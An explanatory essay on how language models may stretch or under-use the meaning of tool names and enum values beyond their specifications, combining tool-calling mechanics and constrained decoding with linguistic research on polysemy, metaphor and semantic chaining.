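# How language models stretch the meaning of tool and action labels beyond their specification

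## Tool names, permitted values and what a model sees of them

A large language model produces text, so developers connect it to tools that let it look up an order, send an email or change a customer's record. A tool is ordinary software that runs when the model writes a request in an agreed format. Developers usually name tools with ordinary words, as in get_weather or send_email. They also use ordinary words for a tool's parameters, which are the blanks the model fills in, and for the closed lists of values that some parameters accept, such as low, high and critical. Each of these names and values is a label. A label's specification is everything that fixes what it stands for: the description, definition, type, permitted values and behaviour of the program behind it.

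A specification may narrow, widen or replace the ordinary English meaning of a label such as "critical". The model learned the ordinary meaning from an enormous body of text, but it receives the specification only with the current request. It is therefore an open question whether a model uses a label as specified or as people ordinarily use the word, and whether its departures from the specification follow the known ways in which word meanings extend.

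In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a firm that moves money for its customers has a support desk where a model reads incoming messages and acts on them through tools. The specification for freeze_account is "blocks outgoing payments only", and the one for archive_ticket is "moves the ticket to storage and permanently deletes attachments". A third tool sets a ticket's priority, and the highest value it accepts is critical, which the developers reserve for "service down for all customers".

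### From declaration to call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks a tool call into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the tools it can call. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code and then sends the result back, and the model writes its final answer or makes more calls.

The tools on offer arrive as declarations. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a developer supplies a name, a plain-text description and an input schema. A schema is the machine-readable part, which declares the parameters, their types and their permitted values. For the priority tool it could look like this:

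```json
{
  "name": "set_priority",
  "description": "Sets the priority of a support ticket.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": {"type": "string"},
      "priority": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["low", "normal", "high", "critical"],
        "description": "critical = service down for all customers"
      }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id", "priority"]
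  }
}
```

The line that begins with "enum" holds the closed list. Developers commonly write such declarations in a standard format called JSON Schema, whose *Enumerated and constant values* describes an enum as "a finite set of acceptable values". The list has no room for definitions, so the meaning of "critical" has to go into the description underneath. But JSON Schema's *Annotations* lists descriptions among the keywords that aren't strictly used for validation. The software that checks a call therefore treats "critical" as a string of eight letters, while the model reads it as an English word with a short note attached.

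Before the model generates anything, the provider pastes the declarations into the prompt. OpenAI's guide describes them as "injected into the system message", the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. Anthropic's published template has a sentence announcing the available functions, followed by the definitions in JSON and then the developer's own instructions. The model's output is also text. In an essay on failed tool calls, the programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that the model emits a passage in a format it learned in training, and the surrounding software interprets that passage as a call (Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*).

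Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) point out in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that models choose among tools from the server name, tool name, description and parameter schema, never from the implementation, which they don't see. They collected the declarations of 367,174 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Among them were 169 tools called send_email, with 78 different sets of parameters, so even a name this plain does not determine what will happen when a model uses the tool.

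None of this depends on JSON. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) had models answer YES or NO to each item on a list in plain English. One item in their customer-service example is "Talk to a Human", which a note limits to explicit requests for a live agent. A customer who is close to tears but has not asked for an agent falls outside the note, although many people would say they should talk to a human.

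### What constrained decoding guarantees

A model writes a call one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Left alone, it can write a priority that is not on the list. Providers prevent this with constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains step by step. The provider's software converts the schema into a grammar. After every token it works out which tokens could legally come next, and it lowers the probability of all the others to zero. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the rule as a formula, here in slightly shortened notation:

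$$q_t(v)=\frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\in V_t]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{u\in V_t}p_t(u)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$ is the set of tokens the schema allows at that step. The term $\mathbf{1}[v\in V_t]$ equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other. Dividing by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes their probabilities sum to one.

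Suppose a model is filling in the priority field for a furious customer's message about a wrong invoice. Each value is a single token, and the model gives 0.50 to urgent, 0.24 to critical, 0.12 to high, 0.03 to normal and 0.01 to low, with the last 0.10 spread over other words. Urgent is not in the enum. The four allowed values have a total probability of $Z_t = 0.40$, so after masking, critical has 0.60, high 0.30, normal 0.075 and low 0.025. Critical now looks like a confident choice, even though the model put half of its probability on a word the enum doesn't allow.

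Since $Z_t$ divides every allowed token alike, the ratio between any two of them does not change: critical was twice as likely as high before the mask and is twice as likely after it. If the model ranked the permitted values wrongly, the mask preserves the wrong ranking. Nor does the definition of critical enter into $V_t$. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* notes that a compiled grammar stays valid when a developer changes only a name or a description. The support desk could rewrite its note so that critical meant "no action needed", and the mask would be the same. (The note still reaches the model through the prompt and can influence $p_t$, as can the name of the field, which the model writes before the value.)

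*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $Z_t$ the feasible mass. When it is far below one, masking changes the distribution a lot. When a value spans several tokens, dividing by $Z_t$ at every step can steer the model towards openings that fit the grammar easily and away from the answer that is right as a whole.

According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the developer gets "a guarantee about the decoding procedure". Even that guarantee has small exceptions. Anthropic warns that a refusal or a cut-off answer may not match the schema, and that an enum value may come back with different capitalization. The larger limit is that a permitted value can still be the wrong one. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without the mask. The share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged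 from 78.6 to 100 percent across the models without the mask, and was 100 percent for all of them with it. But on a task that called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model produced only the search under every condition. Another model produced both calls, correctly formed, but the body of its email was the numbers one to five.

Larger models narrow this gap but don't close it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which tested 21 models on text, reports that even models whose outputs fitted the schema more than 97 percent of the time got 17 to 31 percent of individual values wrong. That figure includes wrong values of every kind, so it isn't a rate of misused labels, but it does show how common they could be in valid output.

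### Stretching, its opposite, and drift

Stretching means using a label for a case that its specification excludes or does not cover, because the word's ordinary meaning includes that case. One example is the furious customer with the wrong invoice. The specification rules out "critical" because the service is running for everyone, but in ordinary English a situation in which the firm is about to lose a customer can be called critical.

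Misreading the other two labels can do more damage. A customer reports that a stranger has logged in to their account and asks the desk to lock it. The model calls freeze_account and replies that the account is secure. The word "freeze" suggests that all activity stops, but the tool blocks only outgoing payments, so the stranger can still log in, read the statements and change the address. In the third case, a customer closes a dispute and asks the desk to keep the file safe for next year's audit. The model calls archive_ticket because people archive what they want to keep, but the tool deletes the scanned contracts in the file.

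The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, and errors such as a date in the wrong format go back to the model so that it can try again. A call that stretches a label's meaning triggers no such error, because its form is valid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes the general point that retries help with invalid JSON but not with wrong answers in valid form.

The definition also contains a causal claim, which a single log entry cannot establish. The model may have marked the angry customer's ticket critical because of the word itself, because it tends to pick the last item in any list, or because it gave the description too little weight. To find out, an experimenter can replace critical with a neutral name (a label with no relevant ordinary meaning, such as K7), leave the specification unchanged and run the same tickets again. If the angry customers' tickets no longer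 get the top priority, the word caused the original choice.

A model can also make the opposite error, under-use, in which it fails to apply a label because the specification is wider than the word's ordinary meaning. For example, a customer asks the desk to erase the passport scan attached to a closed ticket. The archive_ticket tool would do this, because it permanently deletes attachments, but people don't usually think of archiving as a way to destroy something, and the model replies that it cannot delete files. In another case, a customer mentions in passing, with a smiley, that the login page seems to be down for everybody. The specification classes this as "critical", but the model may choose "low" because of the message's casual tone.

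Let $S$ be the set of cases that the specification covers and $O$ the set that the ordinary word covers. A model stretches the label by applying it to a case in $O$ but outside $S$, and under-uses it by withholding it from a case in $S$ but outside $O$. Neither can happen if the sets are identical. The values celsius and fahrenheit, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use to illustrate enums, come close to this because their technical and everyday meanings are the same. When a case belongs to both sets, as most everyday requests probably do, a correct call is no evidence of whether the model followed the specification or the ordinary meaning.

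Drift is a regular gap, over many calls, between how a model uses a label and what the specification says. If the desk's model marks 300 tickets critical in a month, and 90 of them come from customers who are upset while the service runs normally, the label has drifted towards "upset". Ninety mistakes scattered over unrelated kinds of ticket would do as much harm, but they would be noise, and nobody could predict the next one from the word "critical". Drift can be present from the first day and need not grow with time. A model can drift by stretching a label or by under-using it.

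### Errors with other causes

Many tool-call errors have nothing to do with what a word means. The simplest is an invented tool name. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples of wipe_disk, which is made up, and read_files, which is close to a real name. Checking the call against the list of existing tools catches both. The error is also becoming rare. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long practical tasks, found few wrong names among leading models, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting under which the name is always valid.

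A malformed call names a real tool but breaks its schema. Ronacher investigated a case in the coding program Pi, where two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, added made-up keys such as requireUnique to otherwise correct file edits. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 did this about 20 percent of the time. Strict mode eliminated the failure in Ronacher's runs, but it would not have prevented a model from stretching a label, because the label is already in the schema.

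A plain factual error is harder to tell from stretching, since the call is well formed in both cases. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an incident from the development of a manufacturing analytics platform, built on a simulated plant, in which an agent was asked about defects at a bonding station. Its model filled the identifier field with a plausible invention, the query returned zero rows, and the model reported excellent quality. In a controlled run of 72 calls, 43 percent of the identifiers were made up. The model had used the field for its proper purpose but had the facts wrong. On the support desk, a model that misreads a status page, concludes that the service is down everywhere and chooses "critical" has also made a factual error, because it applied the label as specified given what it took to be true.

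Existing error counts do not separate values stretched beyond their specified meaning from other wrong values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises ToolScan, a classification with seven error types, including wrong function names, wrong argument names and wrong argument values. A stretched use of "critical" would count as a wrong argument value, as would an invented identifier or a mistyped date.

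Sometimes the specification is at fault. "Service down for all customers" leaves open what to do when one of two regions is offline. Two careful employees could disagree about it, so neither choice by the model would depart from the specification. The specification is also at fault when a limit exists only in the code. If the description of archive_ticket read "Archives a ticket", the model would have only the word "archive" to go by, and the developer would be responsible for the lost contracts. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for this, which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets. Stretching is clearest when a person could, but the model still follows the ordinary meaning of the label instead of its specification.

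The customer's message can also be unclear, and models rarely leave a field blank to signal this. *CASCADE* (2026) reports that the developers of a biomedical system tried three ambiguous queries on two models, and in all six calls the model filled in an optional enum field. *PhantomFill* (2026) studied required fields that could not be filled truthfully. The only configuration that neither invented data nor broke the format was a frontier model whose schema offered an escape value, an option for cases in which no other value fits. So when a message does not state how many customers are affected, a model that chooses "critical" may be guessing at the facts, and its choice is then no evidence of how it interprets the word. To isolate stretching, a test case has to state that the service is up for everyone else.

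## The ways in which a word takes on new meanings

A model that marks a ticket "critical" because the customer is angry stretches the label beyond its specification. People also stretch words beyond their established meanings, and linguists have described the usual ways they do this. If models stretch labels in the same ways, the direction of an error should be predictable from the label.

### One word, several senses

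A word is polysemous if a single form has two or more related senses. Falkum and Vicente's *Polysemy* gives the example of "line", since people draw lines, read them, wait in them and hang washing on them. Homonyms have unrelated meanings, as with a river bank and a savings bank, and linguists usually treat them as separate words that happen to look alike.

A word can also cover different things without having different senses. A neighbour may be a man or a woman, but as Geeraerts points out in *Sense individuation*, nobody who hears "our neighbour is leaving for a vacation" asks which sense of the word the speaker means. Geeraerts calls a word vague when its meaning leaves a detail like this open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains that philosophers tend to call this generality and keep "vague" for words with borderline cases, such as "bald". The support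 desk's definition of "critical", "service down for all customers", is general because it leaves open whether a failed server or a cut cable caused the outage. It is also vague in the philosophers' sense, because a service that takes four minutes to load is a borderline case of being down.

Linguists have several tests for separate meanings, and Geeraerts tries them on "port". Under a test from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a word has two meanings if it can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. Sandeman, for example, is a port in the sense of a wine but not in the sense of a harbour. Another test uses the word once for both meanings and checks for zeugma, the odd effect this produces when the meanings are separate. "At midnight the ship passed the port, and so did the bartender" sounds absurd if the ship passed a harbour and the bartender passed a bottle. So does "The colours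 and the feathers are light", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Under a test that goes back to Aristotle, a word has one meaning if a single definition covers every use and still sets the word apart from other words. "Person who lives next door" does this for "neighbour". No definition does this for "port", because one broad enough to cover both the wine and the harbour, such as "thing", would also cover chairs.

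These tests give different results for "dog", which can mean the species or only its males. The word has two senses by Quine's test, because "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" makes sense if Lady is female. It has only one sense by Aristotle's test, because a definition of the species already covers every male.

The same test for separate senses can give different results depending on the wording. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, but "still thought provoking though yellowed with age" sounds natural, even though both sentences refer to the text and the paper at once. Geeraerts also reports a series of sentences by the linguist D. A. Cruse, in which John likes blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, and so on through clothes and aftershave to vintage port and marshmallows. Each pair sounds normal, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" doesn't.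 Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to ask how many senses "like" has.

*Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* defends the tests. It argues that the case against them depends on disputed assumptions about sentences that ascribe seemingly incompatible properties to one thing, though it concedes that the tests may be much harder to carry out than people thought. This difficulty means we can't always tell whether a model gave the label "critical" a new sense or applied an old one loosely. An experimenter can still compare the model's choice with the specification.

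### Widening and metonymy

In widening, a word loses one of the conditions on its use and so covers more cases. Geeraerts describes a 2013 cover of *The Economist* that showed two Italian politicians, Beppe Grillo and Silvio Berlusconi, under the caption "Send in the clowns". Grillo had been a professional comedian, so he was a clown in a widened sense that no longer requires a circus or a costume. Berlusconi was a clown only by metaphor, as a man who behaved foolishly. The example is hard to analyze because one plural noun covers both men, Grillo through widening and Berlusconi through metaphor.

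Narrowing is the opposite of widening. "Corn" once meant grain of any kind, and came to mean wheat in England, oats in Scotland and maize in the United States. Geeraerts considers such a change complete when people understand the new meaning without help from the context.

A specification narrows a word's meaning by stipulation. For example, the support desk's developers reserve "critical" for a total outage. If a model also uses the word when the service is down for one large customer, it has dropped the condition "for all customers". This widens the specified meaning but not the ordinary English one, because people already call such an outage critical. The developers' narrow sense also fails Geeraerts's criterion, since the model has it only while the definition is in the prompt.

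Metonymy extends a word to something associated with what it normally stands for, whether or not the two are alike. A driver who says "I am parked on G Street" means the car. Some metonymies follow regular patterns. *Systematic word meta-sense extension* (Yu, 2023) cites the one that lets "chicken" and "lamb" name both an animal and its meat, and a diner who knows the pattern will understand "crocodile" the first time they see it on a menu. A harder case, which Geeraerts takes from the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, is "The newspaper has decided to change its size." Here "newspaper" stands for both the publisher, which makes the decision, and the printed object, which changes size.

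A customer might ask a support desk to put a signed contract into long-term storage. The contract is attached to a ticket, so the model calls archive_ticket, as if the ticket stood for the contract. The tool stores the ticket but permanently deletes the contract.

### Metaphor as an alignment of relations

Metaphor applies a word from one domain to another. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposed a theory of analogy and treated most metaphors as analogies. The theory distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun").

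Take the comparison "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system". The solar system is the base, the domain that supplies the knowledge, and the atom is the target. A listener first pairs each object $b_i$ in the base with an object $t_i$ in the target: the sun with the nucleus, and the planet with the electron. Three rules then determine what carries over:

$$A(b_i)\not\rightarrow A(t_i)$$

$$R(b_i,b_j)\rightarrow R(t_i,t_j)$$

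$$R'\big(R_1(b_i,b_j),\,R_2(b_k,b_l)\big)\rightarrow R'\big(R_1(t_i,t_j),\,R_2(t_k,t_l)\big)$$

The top line discards attributes $A$, so people don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. The middle line keeps relations $R$, so they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun. The bottom line concerns relations between relations, such as one event causing another, and expresses what Gentner calls the systematicity principle, that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. For example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass to the atom, because it belongs to the system of forces that explains why planets revolve.

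Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that analogy works by a mapping of this kind. But such a mapping doesn't fit every metaphor, such as "She's a giraffe" from her 1983 paper, which conveys a single attribute, height.

The tool freeze_account, which blocks only outgoing payments, shows how an alignment can produce a false inference. In a frozen pipe, water can't flow in either direction. Pairing the water with money and the pipe with the account implies that no money can enter or leave. A model might therefore tell a customer that the freeze will block an unwanted incoming transfer, and the money would arrive anyway.

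A metaphor can become an ordinary sense of a word, as with "freezing" an account, which most people say without thinking of ice. Bowdle and Gentner (2005) offer an explanation in *The Career of Metaphor*. On first reading "An obsession is a tumor", a person has to compare obsessions with tumors. If they later read that doubt is a tumor and that a grudge is a tumor, they find the same shared relations each time, and "tumor" gradually acquires a second, more general sense of something that grows inside a person and does harm. The reader can then classify a new case under that sense without making the comparison. "Roadblock" has already gone through this change and now means any obstacle to a goal.

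To test this, Bowdle and Gentner compared metaphors ("X is a Y"), which are phrased as classifications, with similes ("X is like a Y"), which are phrased as comparisons. Sixteen students rated their preference between the two forms on a ten-point scale, where higher scores favored the metaphor. New figurative statements averaged 2.81 and conventional ones 4.35. In a second experiment, students understood new statements faster as similes (2.9 seconds against 3.2) and conventional ones faster as metaphors (2.1 against 2.3), although the difference for conventional ones was not reliable across statements.

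Their third experiment tried to make metaphors conventional in the laboratory. Forty-eight students read pairs of new similes with the same final word, such as "An acrobat is like a butterfly" and "A figure skater is like a butterfly", and completed a third. Later they rated a new statement with that word. Their preference for the metaphor form was 3.87, compared with 3.52 for words they hadn't seen and 3.62 for words they had seen in literal comparisons. Metaphors that were already conventional scored above 6, so three similes raised the preference only a small part of the way to that level.

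A rival explanation is aptness, or how well a comparison suits its subject, because the conventional statements were also more apt. Bowdle and Gentner found no significant correlation between aptness and the speed advantage of similes. But when other psychologists contrasted the two factors in experiments published in 2006, aptness predicted both the preference for metaphors and the speed of understanding, while conventionality did not do so reliably. This dispute is about how people process metaphors. Words like "blockbuster", which originally named a bomb able to demolish a city block, clearly show that metaphors turn into ordinary senses.

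The phrase "freeze an account" appears many times in a model's training text, so the model may have learned it as a fixed expression. A wrong call to freeze_account therefore would not show that the model had interpreted the label by comparing money to ice.

### Borrowing the nearest word

Sometimes a speaker extends a word because no existing word has the required meaning. *Word Sense Extension* (Yu and Xu, 2023) describes a speaker who has something new to express and picks a word whose existing senses are close to it. Yu and Xu, like others, model this choice with probabilities. The link between the old and new senses may be a metaphor, as in "the neck of a bottle", but the gap in the vocabulary distinguishes this route from others.

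A full vocabulary should then make extension less likely, and Bowdle and Gentner give an example. "An encyclopedia is a silver mine" is easy to understand, and silver mines are valuable. But "silver mine" is unlikely to become a general term for a source of valuable things, because "gold mine" already has that meaning. They draw on the psycholinguist Eve Clark's principle that an established word blocks a new use that would be its synonym.

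An enum creates gaps on purpose. Suppose a customer writes that an intruder is in their account at this moment. Left free, a model might label the ticket "security", but the list contains only low, normal, high and critical, and "critical" may be the nearest word. If the gap is the cause, adding a value for security incidents should put an end to the error. (With tools there is a further possible cause, since a model may call one simply because its parameters fit the request.)

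A young child who knows only a few dozen words may call cows and horses "dog", an error that psychologists call overextension. The child's concept of a dog may be too broad and include other four-legged animals. Or the child may know that a cow is different but not know the word "cow", or be unable to recall it in time.

Psychologists can compare these explanations by showing a child pictures of a dog and a cow and asking for the dog. A child whose concept doesn't distinguish the animals should pick either one, whereas a child who merely lacks a word should pick the dog. Many children do pick the dog, including some who call cows "dog", so a missing word probably explains a good share of overextensions. It doesn't explain all of them, because some children pick the wrong animal. A correct choice also doesn't rule out a broad concept, since a child who has one may still point to the dog as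 its best example. *Learning polysemous word senses* (2025) reports that preschoolers also have some understanding of how predictable a word's legitimate new senses can be.

An experimenter can make the same comparison with a model by asking whether the intruder's ticket meets the definition of "critical" and then having the model set the priority. If the model answers no but still chooses "critical", it has applied the definition correctly when asked, so the error must have another cause.

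### Chains and radial categories

Once a word has a new sense, people can extend that sense too, which is called chaining. *ChainNet* (Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the word "march", which means walking in step. The word also means, by metonymy, the people who do so, as in "The march approached the town hall". People then extend this sense of a moving crowd by metaphor when they speak of the march of science. Each link makes sense on its own, although scientific progress has little in common with walking in step.

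The linguist George Lakoff made chaining part of a general theory of categories in 1987. In his theory, a radial category has a central case and extensions of it that no rule could have predicted. The central case of a mother, for example, gives birth to a child and raises it. Foster mothers and birth mothers each do only part of this, and people understand both by reference to the central case. Book excerptise's *Women, fire and dangerous things*, a set of notes and extracts from Lakoff's book, includes a longer chain from Japanese, which has special words for counting things. The word *hon* counts long, thin objects such as pencils and staffs. Its use extends to contests fought with staffs or swords, then to judo contests, which involve no weapons, and even to contests over Zen riddles, which have no relevant property in common with pencils.

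Lakoff's most famous example is a class of nouns in Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of Australia, that includes women, the sun, fire and a stinging grub. In his account, myth connects women with the sun, the sun causes sunburn, and sunburn is linked to the grub. Plaster and Polinsky dispute this account in *Women are not dangerous things*. A linguist who already knows where a chain ends can nearly always find links that lead there, which is one reason for caution. Lakoff's supporters point out that as the language declined, many of the youngest speakers kept women in the class but lost the sun, fire and the rest, as one would expect if women were the centre. But the same pattern would appear if those speakers had simply learned a rule that the class is for females.

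### Chaining in a real dictionary

According to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, most theories of chaining had been based on toy examples. They built ChainNet to apply the idea to many real dictionary entries. Three linguistics undergraduates annotated 6,500 English words, with 22,178 noun senses, from a computational dictionary called the Open English Wordnet. For each word they chose a prototypical sense, roughly the one that comes to mind when people hear the word on its own. They then linked every other sense to the sense it extends by metaphor or metonymy. When a word had unrelated meanings, such as "bridge" the structure and "bridge" the card game, they chose a separate prototype for each.

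A metonymy link records only which senses it connects. For a metaphor, the annotators also listed features of the starting sense by completing "This thing ...", and marked each feature as kept, lost or modified. For example, a railway train is a mode of transport, is a series of carriages and is pulled from the front. In "a train of disasters", the series of carriages becomes a series of consequences, while the train of a bride's gown keeps only being pulled from the front.

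The annotators often disagreed about a word's prototype, the sense from which its other senses start. They made the same connections between senses 75 percent of the time across all words in the agreement study, and 91 percent of the time for words on which they had chosen the same prototype. Some disagreements came from personal history. Two annotators saw no relation between the host of a party and the Communion bread called the host, but the third recorded a metaphor, having learned at a Catholic school that the bread "hosted" the Holy Spirit. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that a word's senses can usually be linked in several valid chains, some radically different.

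Present-day chains of senses also differ from historical ones. For 17 percent of words, the annotators grouped the senses differently from the etymological data, and in 95 percent of those cases they judged historically related senses to be unrelated. For example, the bridge of a ship got its name from paddle steamers, where it was an actual bridge across the deck, but few speakers now see the link.

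ChainNet is weaker evidence about how long chains become, because its annotation software favoured short ones. To improve agreement between annotators, the software by default prevented them from extending a metaphor with another metaphor or attaching a metonymy to anything except a prototype, though they could override this. ChainNet also has no link for widening and covers only nouns, whereas "freeze" and "archive" are verbs in the tool names and "critical" is an adjective.

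As with other words, more than one chain of extensions can validly explain a label's new meaning. A model might mark an angry customer's ticket "critical" by widening the word from a total outage to any serious problem, or by metonymy, because outages usually come with angry messages. Both routes lead to the same wrong value, so the ticket alone can't show which one the model took, if either.

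## Models that predict which word is extended to a new meaning

In ChainNet (Hall Maudslay et al.), annotators could see all of a word's senses when they linked them into chains. Researchers test chaining more strictly by hiding one sense of a word, or cutting off the historical record at a certain year, and having a model predict which word people use for the missing meaning. If chaining passes this test, and if language models choose labels by a similar rule, the ordinary uses of "critical" should help predict which tickets a model will wrongly label "critical".

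### Two measures of closeness

Chaining models represent each use of a word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program derives from the surrounding text, so uses in similar contexts get similar vectors. The model also represents the new meaning as a vector and compares it with the existing uses of every candidate word. *Infinite Mixture Chaining* (Yu and Xu, 2025) sets out the main ways of making this comparison, which come from rival psychological theories of categories.

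According to prototype theory, a category has one central representation. The model therefore averages all the uses of a word and measures how far the new meaning is from that average. In simplified notation:

$$P_{\text{prototype}}(w\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-s\,\lVert x-\bar u\rVert^2\big),\qquad \bar u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

Here $x$ is the new meaning, $w$ is a candidate word, $u_1$ to $u_n$ are its existing uses and $\bar u$ is their average. The exponential converts the distance between the new meaning and the average, $\lVert x-\bar u\rVert$, into a similarity that is one at zero distance and approaches zero as the distance grows. The sensitivity $s$ sets how quickly the similarity falls. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The model computes the value for each candidate and then scales the results so that they add up to one.

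According to exemplar theory, people store the individual members of a category that they have met. The model therefore computes the similarity to each use separately and averages the similarities:

$$P_{\text{exemplar}}(w\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(-s\,\lVert x-u_i\rVert^2\big)$$

The two formulas can pick different words when a candidate has several senses. Suppose the candidates for naming the sleeping compartments in a capsule hotel are "cell" and "office", and all the uses lie on one line, with the new meaning at 0 and $s=1$. "Cell" has a prison use at 0.2 and a biological use at 3.8, while "office" has uses at 0.9 and 1.1. The average for "cell" is 2, which is far from the new meaning and from both of its own uses, so its prototype score is only 0.02, against 0.37 for "office". The exemplar model gives "cell" a score of 0.48, almost all of it from the prison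 use, and "office" a score of 0.37.

Nearest-neighbour chaining is more extreme, because it counts only the closest use. "Cell" would then score 0.96, however many unrelated uses it had.

### Splitting a word in two

To test these formulas, researchers need extensions that they know about and the model doesn't. In *Word Sense Extension*, Yu and Xu created them by splitting words. For example, "arrive" can mean to reach a place or, as in "arrive at a conclusion", to achieve a goal. Yu and Xu replaced the word with one made-up token wherever it had the second meaning and with another everywhere else. The model then had to choose from 100 tokens to fill the gap in a sentence such as "They finally ___ at a conclusion after a long debate". One of the 100 was the token that had replaced "arrive" in its other uses.

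A ready-made language model would be unsuitable here, since "arrive at a conclusion" would have appeared many times in its training data and it could simply reproduce the phrase. Yu and Xu therefore trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch on the altered text. They used 1.47 million Wikipedia sentences containing 7,599 English words, with an average of 4.27 senses per word, which a program had labelled. They hid one randomly chosen sense of each word and repeated the whole procedure five times.

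Yu and Xu's main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 if it ranks the correct token first, 1/2 if second, 1/4 if fourth and so on, and the result is the average score, expressed as a percentage. They tested each model after its basic training and again after extra training on known extensions. The extra training used 70 percent of the words, and the test used the rest.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank, no extra training | Mean reciprocal rank, extra training | Correct token first, no extra training | Correct token first, extra training |
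|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.21 | 5.21 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| BERT filling the gap | 15.57 | 37.09 | 16.34% | 28.99% |
| Prototype chaining | 29.96 | 48.04 | 21.50% | 35.78% |
| Exemplar chaining | 34.25 | 53.79 | 29.17% | 37.82% |

The exemplar model did best on both measures. The extra training helped with words that were not part of it, which suggests that different words extend in similar ways. (One baseline result is odd. A model that ranks the correct token first in 16.34 percent of trials should have a mean reciprocal rank of at least 16.34, not 15.57, so Yu and Xu may have averaged the two measures differently.)

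The comparison with BERT is somewhat uneven because BERT saw only the sentence with its gap, while the chaining models also had a vector for the intended meaning. But a second baseline that did use the intended meaning scored even lower than BERT, at 11.89 and 33.55, so the extra information doesn't explain the chaining models' lead.

Some hidden senses were easy to find because WordNet, the dictionary behind the labels, divides senses so finely that a hidden sense could be almost the same as one the model had already seen. The wrong answers were also a random sample of other words, while a speaker chooses from a whole vocabulary that includes near-synonyms. Yu and Xu picked the hidden sense at random, so the model sometimes had to predict an older sense from a newer one, the reverse of the historical order.

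Yu and Xu supplied the chaining rule and the language model supplied only the vectors, so the scores also aren't evidence that a language model extends words by chaining when it writes freely. When BERT filled the gap using its own probabilities, it tended to rank literal paraphrases highest. In a sentence about reporters who "cover" breaking news, its top words were "work", "take", "write", "report" and "send". It ranked "cover" 54th out of 100, while the exemplar model ranked it fourth. For a prisoner's "cell", BERT ranked the word 63rd and the exemplar model ranked it second.

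A preference for literal words would protect against stretching in ordinary prose, but not in an enum that lacks the literal word.

Yu and Xu also tested whether learning about extensions helps a program interpret words. They took an existing program that picks the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence and gave its language model the same extra training. On senses that had never appeared in the program's own training, its score rose from 67.8 to 71.5 out of 100. The extra training also helped with rare senses. For example, the sense of "shrink" meaning "draw back with fear or pain" had appeared only once in the program's own training. The program originally labelled "shrinking out of sight" as a change in physical size, but it chose the correct sense after the extra training.

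### Metaphors and relational similarity

Chaining does badly on strong metaphors. Even after the extra training, the exemplar model ranked "grasp" only 43rd for the sense "understand". Habibi, Kemp and Xu (2020) suggest in *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories* that this is because chaining links closely related meanings, while a metaphor can connect meanings that are far apart. Seizing a branch and understanding an argument have few features in common, but they share relations of the kind Gentner described, because in both cases someone gets hold of something and can then use it.

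Yu's study of meta-senses adds relational similarity to chaining. A meta-sense is a broad class of meanings, such as items or information. Many verbs apply to both classes, since people get, grasp and sell items and also get, grasp and sell information. Someone who has noticed the pattern can work out what it means to steal information without having heard the phrase. The study represents the step from one class to the other as a difference between two averages:

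$$z(w)=h(w,m)-h(w,m')$$

Here $h(w,m)$ and $h(w,m')$ are the average vectors of a word $w$ in the first and second meta-senses, and $z(w)$ is the difference between them. Plain chaining, which Yu calls associative, favours extensions between close meanings, where $z(w)$ is short. The analogical version is trained so that $z(w_1)$ and $z(w_2)$ are alike for two words that extend from the same first meta-sense to the same second one, even when both differences are long. If the vectors for "get" and "grasp" shift in the same direction from items to information, the vector for "steal" should too.

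Yu tested this on 7,346 words and 50 pairs of meta-senses, again with split words, a model trained from scratch and 100 candidates. The analogical version did better overall than plain chaining, and its advantage was greatest on three of the 50 pairs, all typical metaphors. Accuracy rose from 8.7 to 36.1 percent for the extension from a light box to a light colour. It rose from 11.0 to 35.7 percent for wasting food to wasting time, and from 13.3 to 36.8 percent for reaching a destination to reaching a goal. Both versions did better when the two meanings were close.

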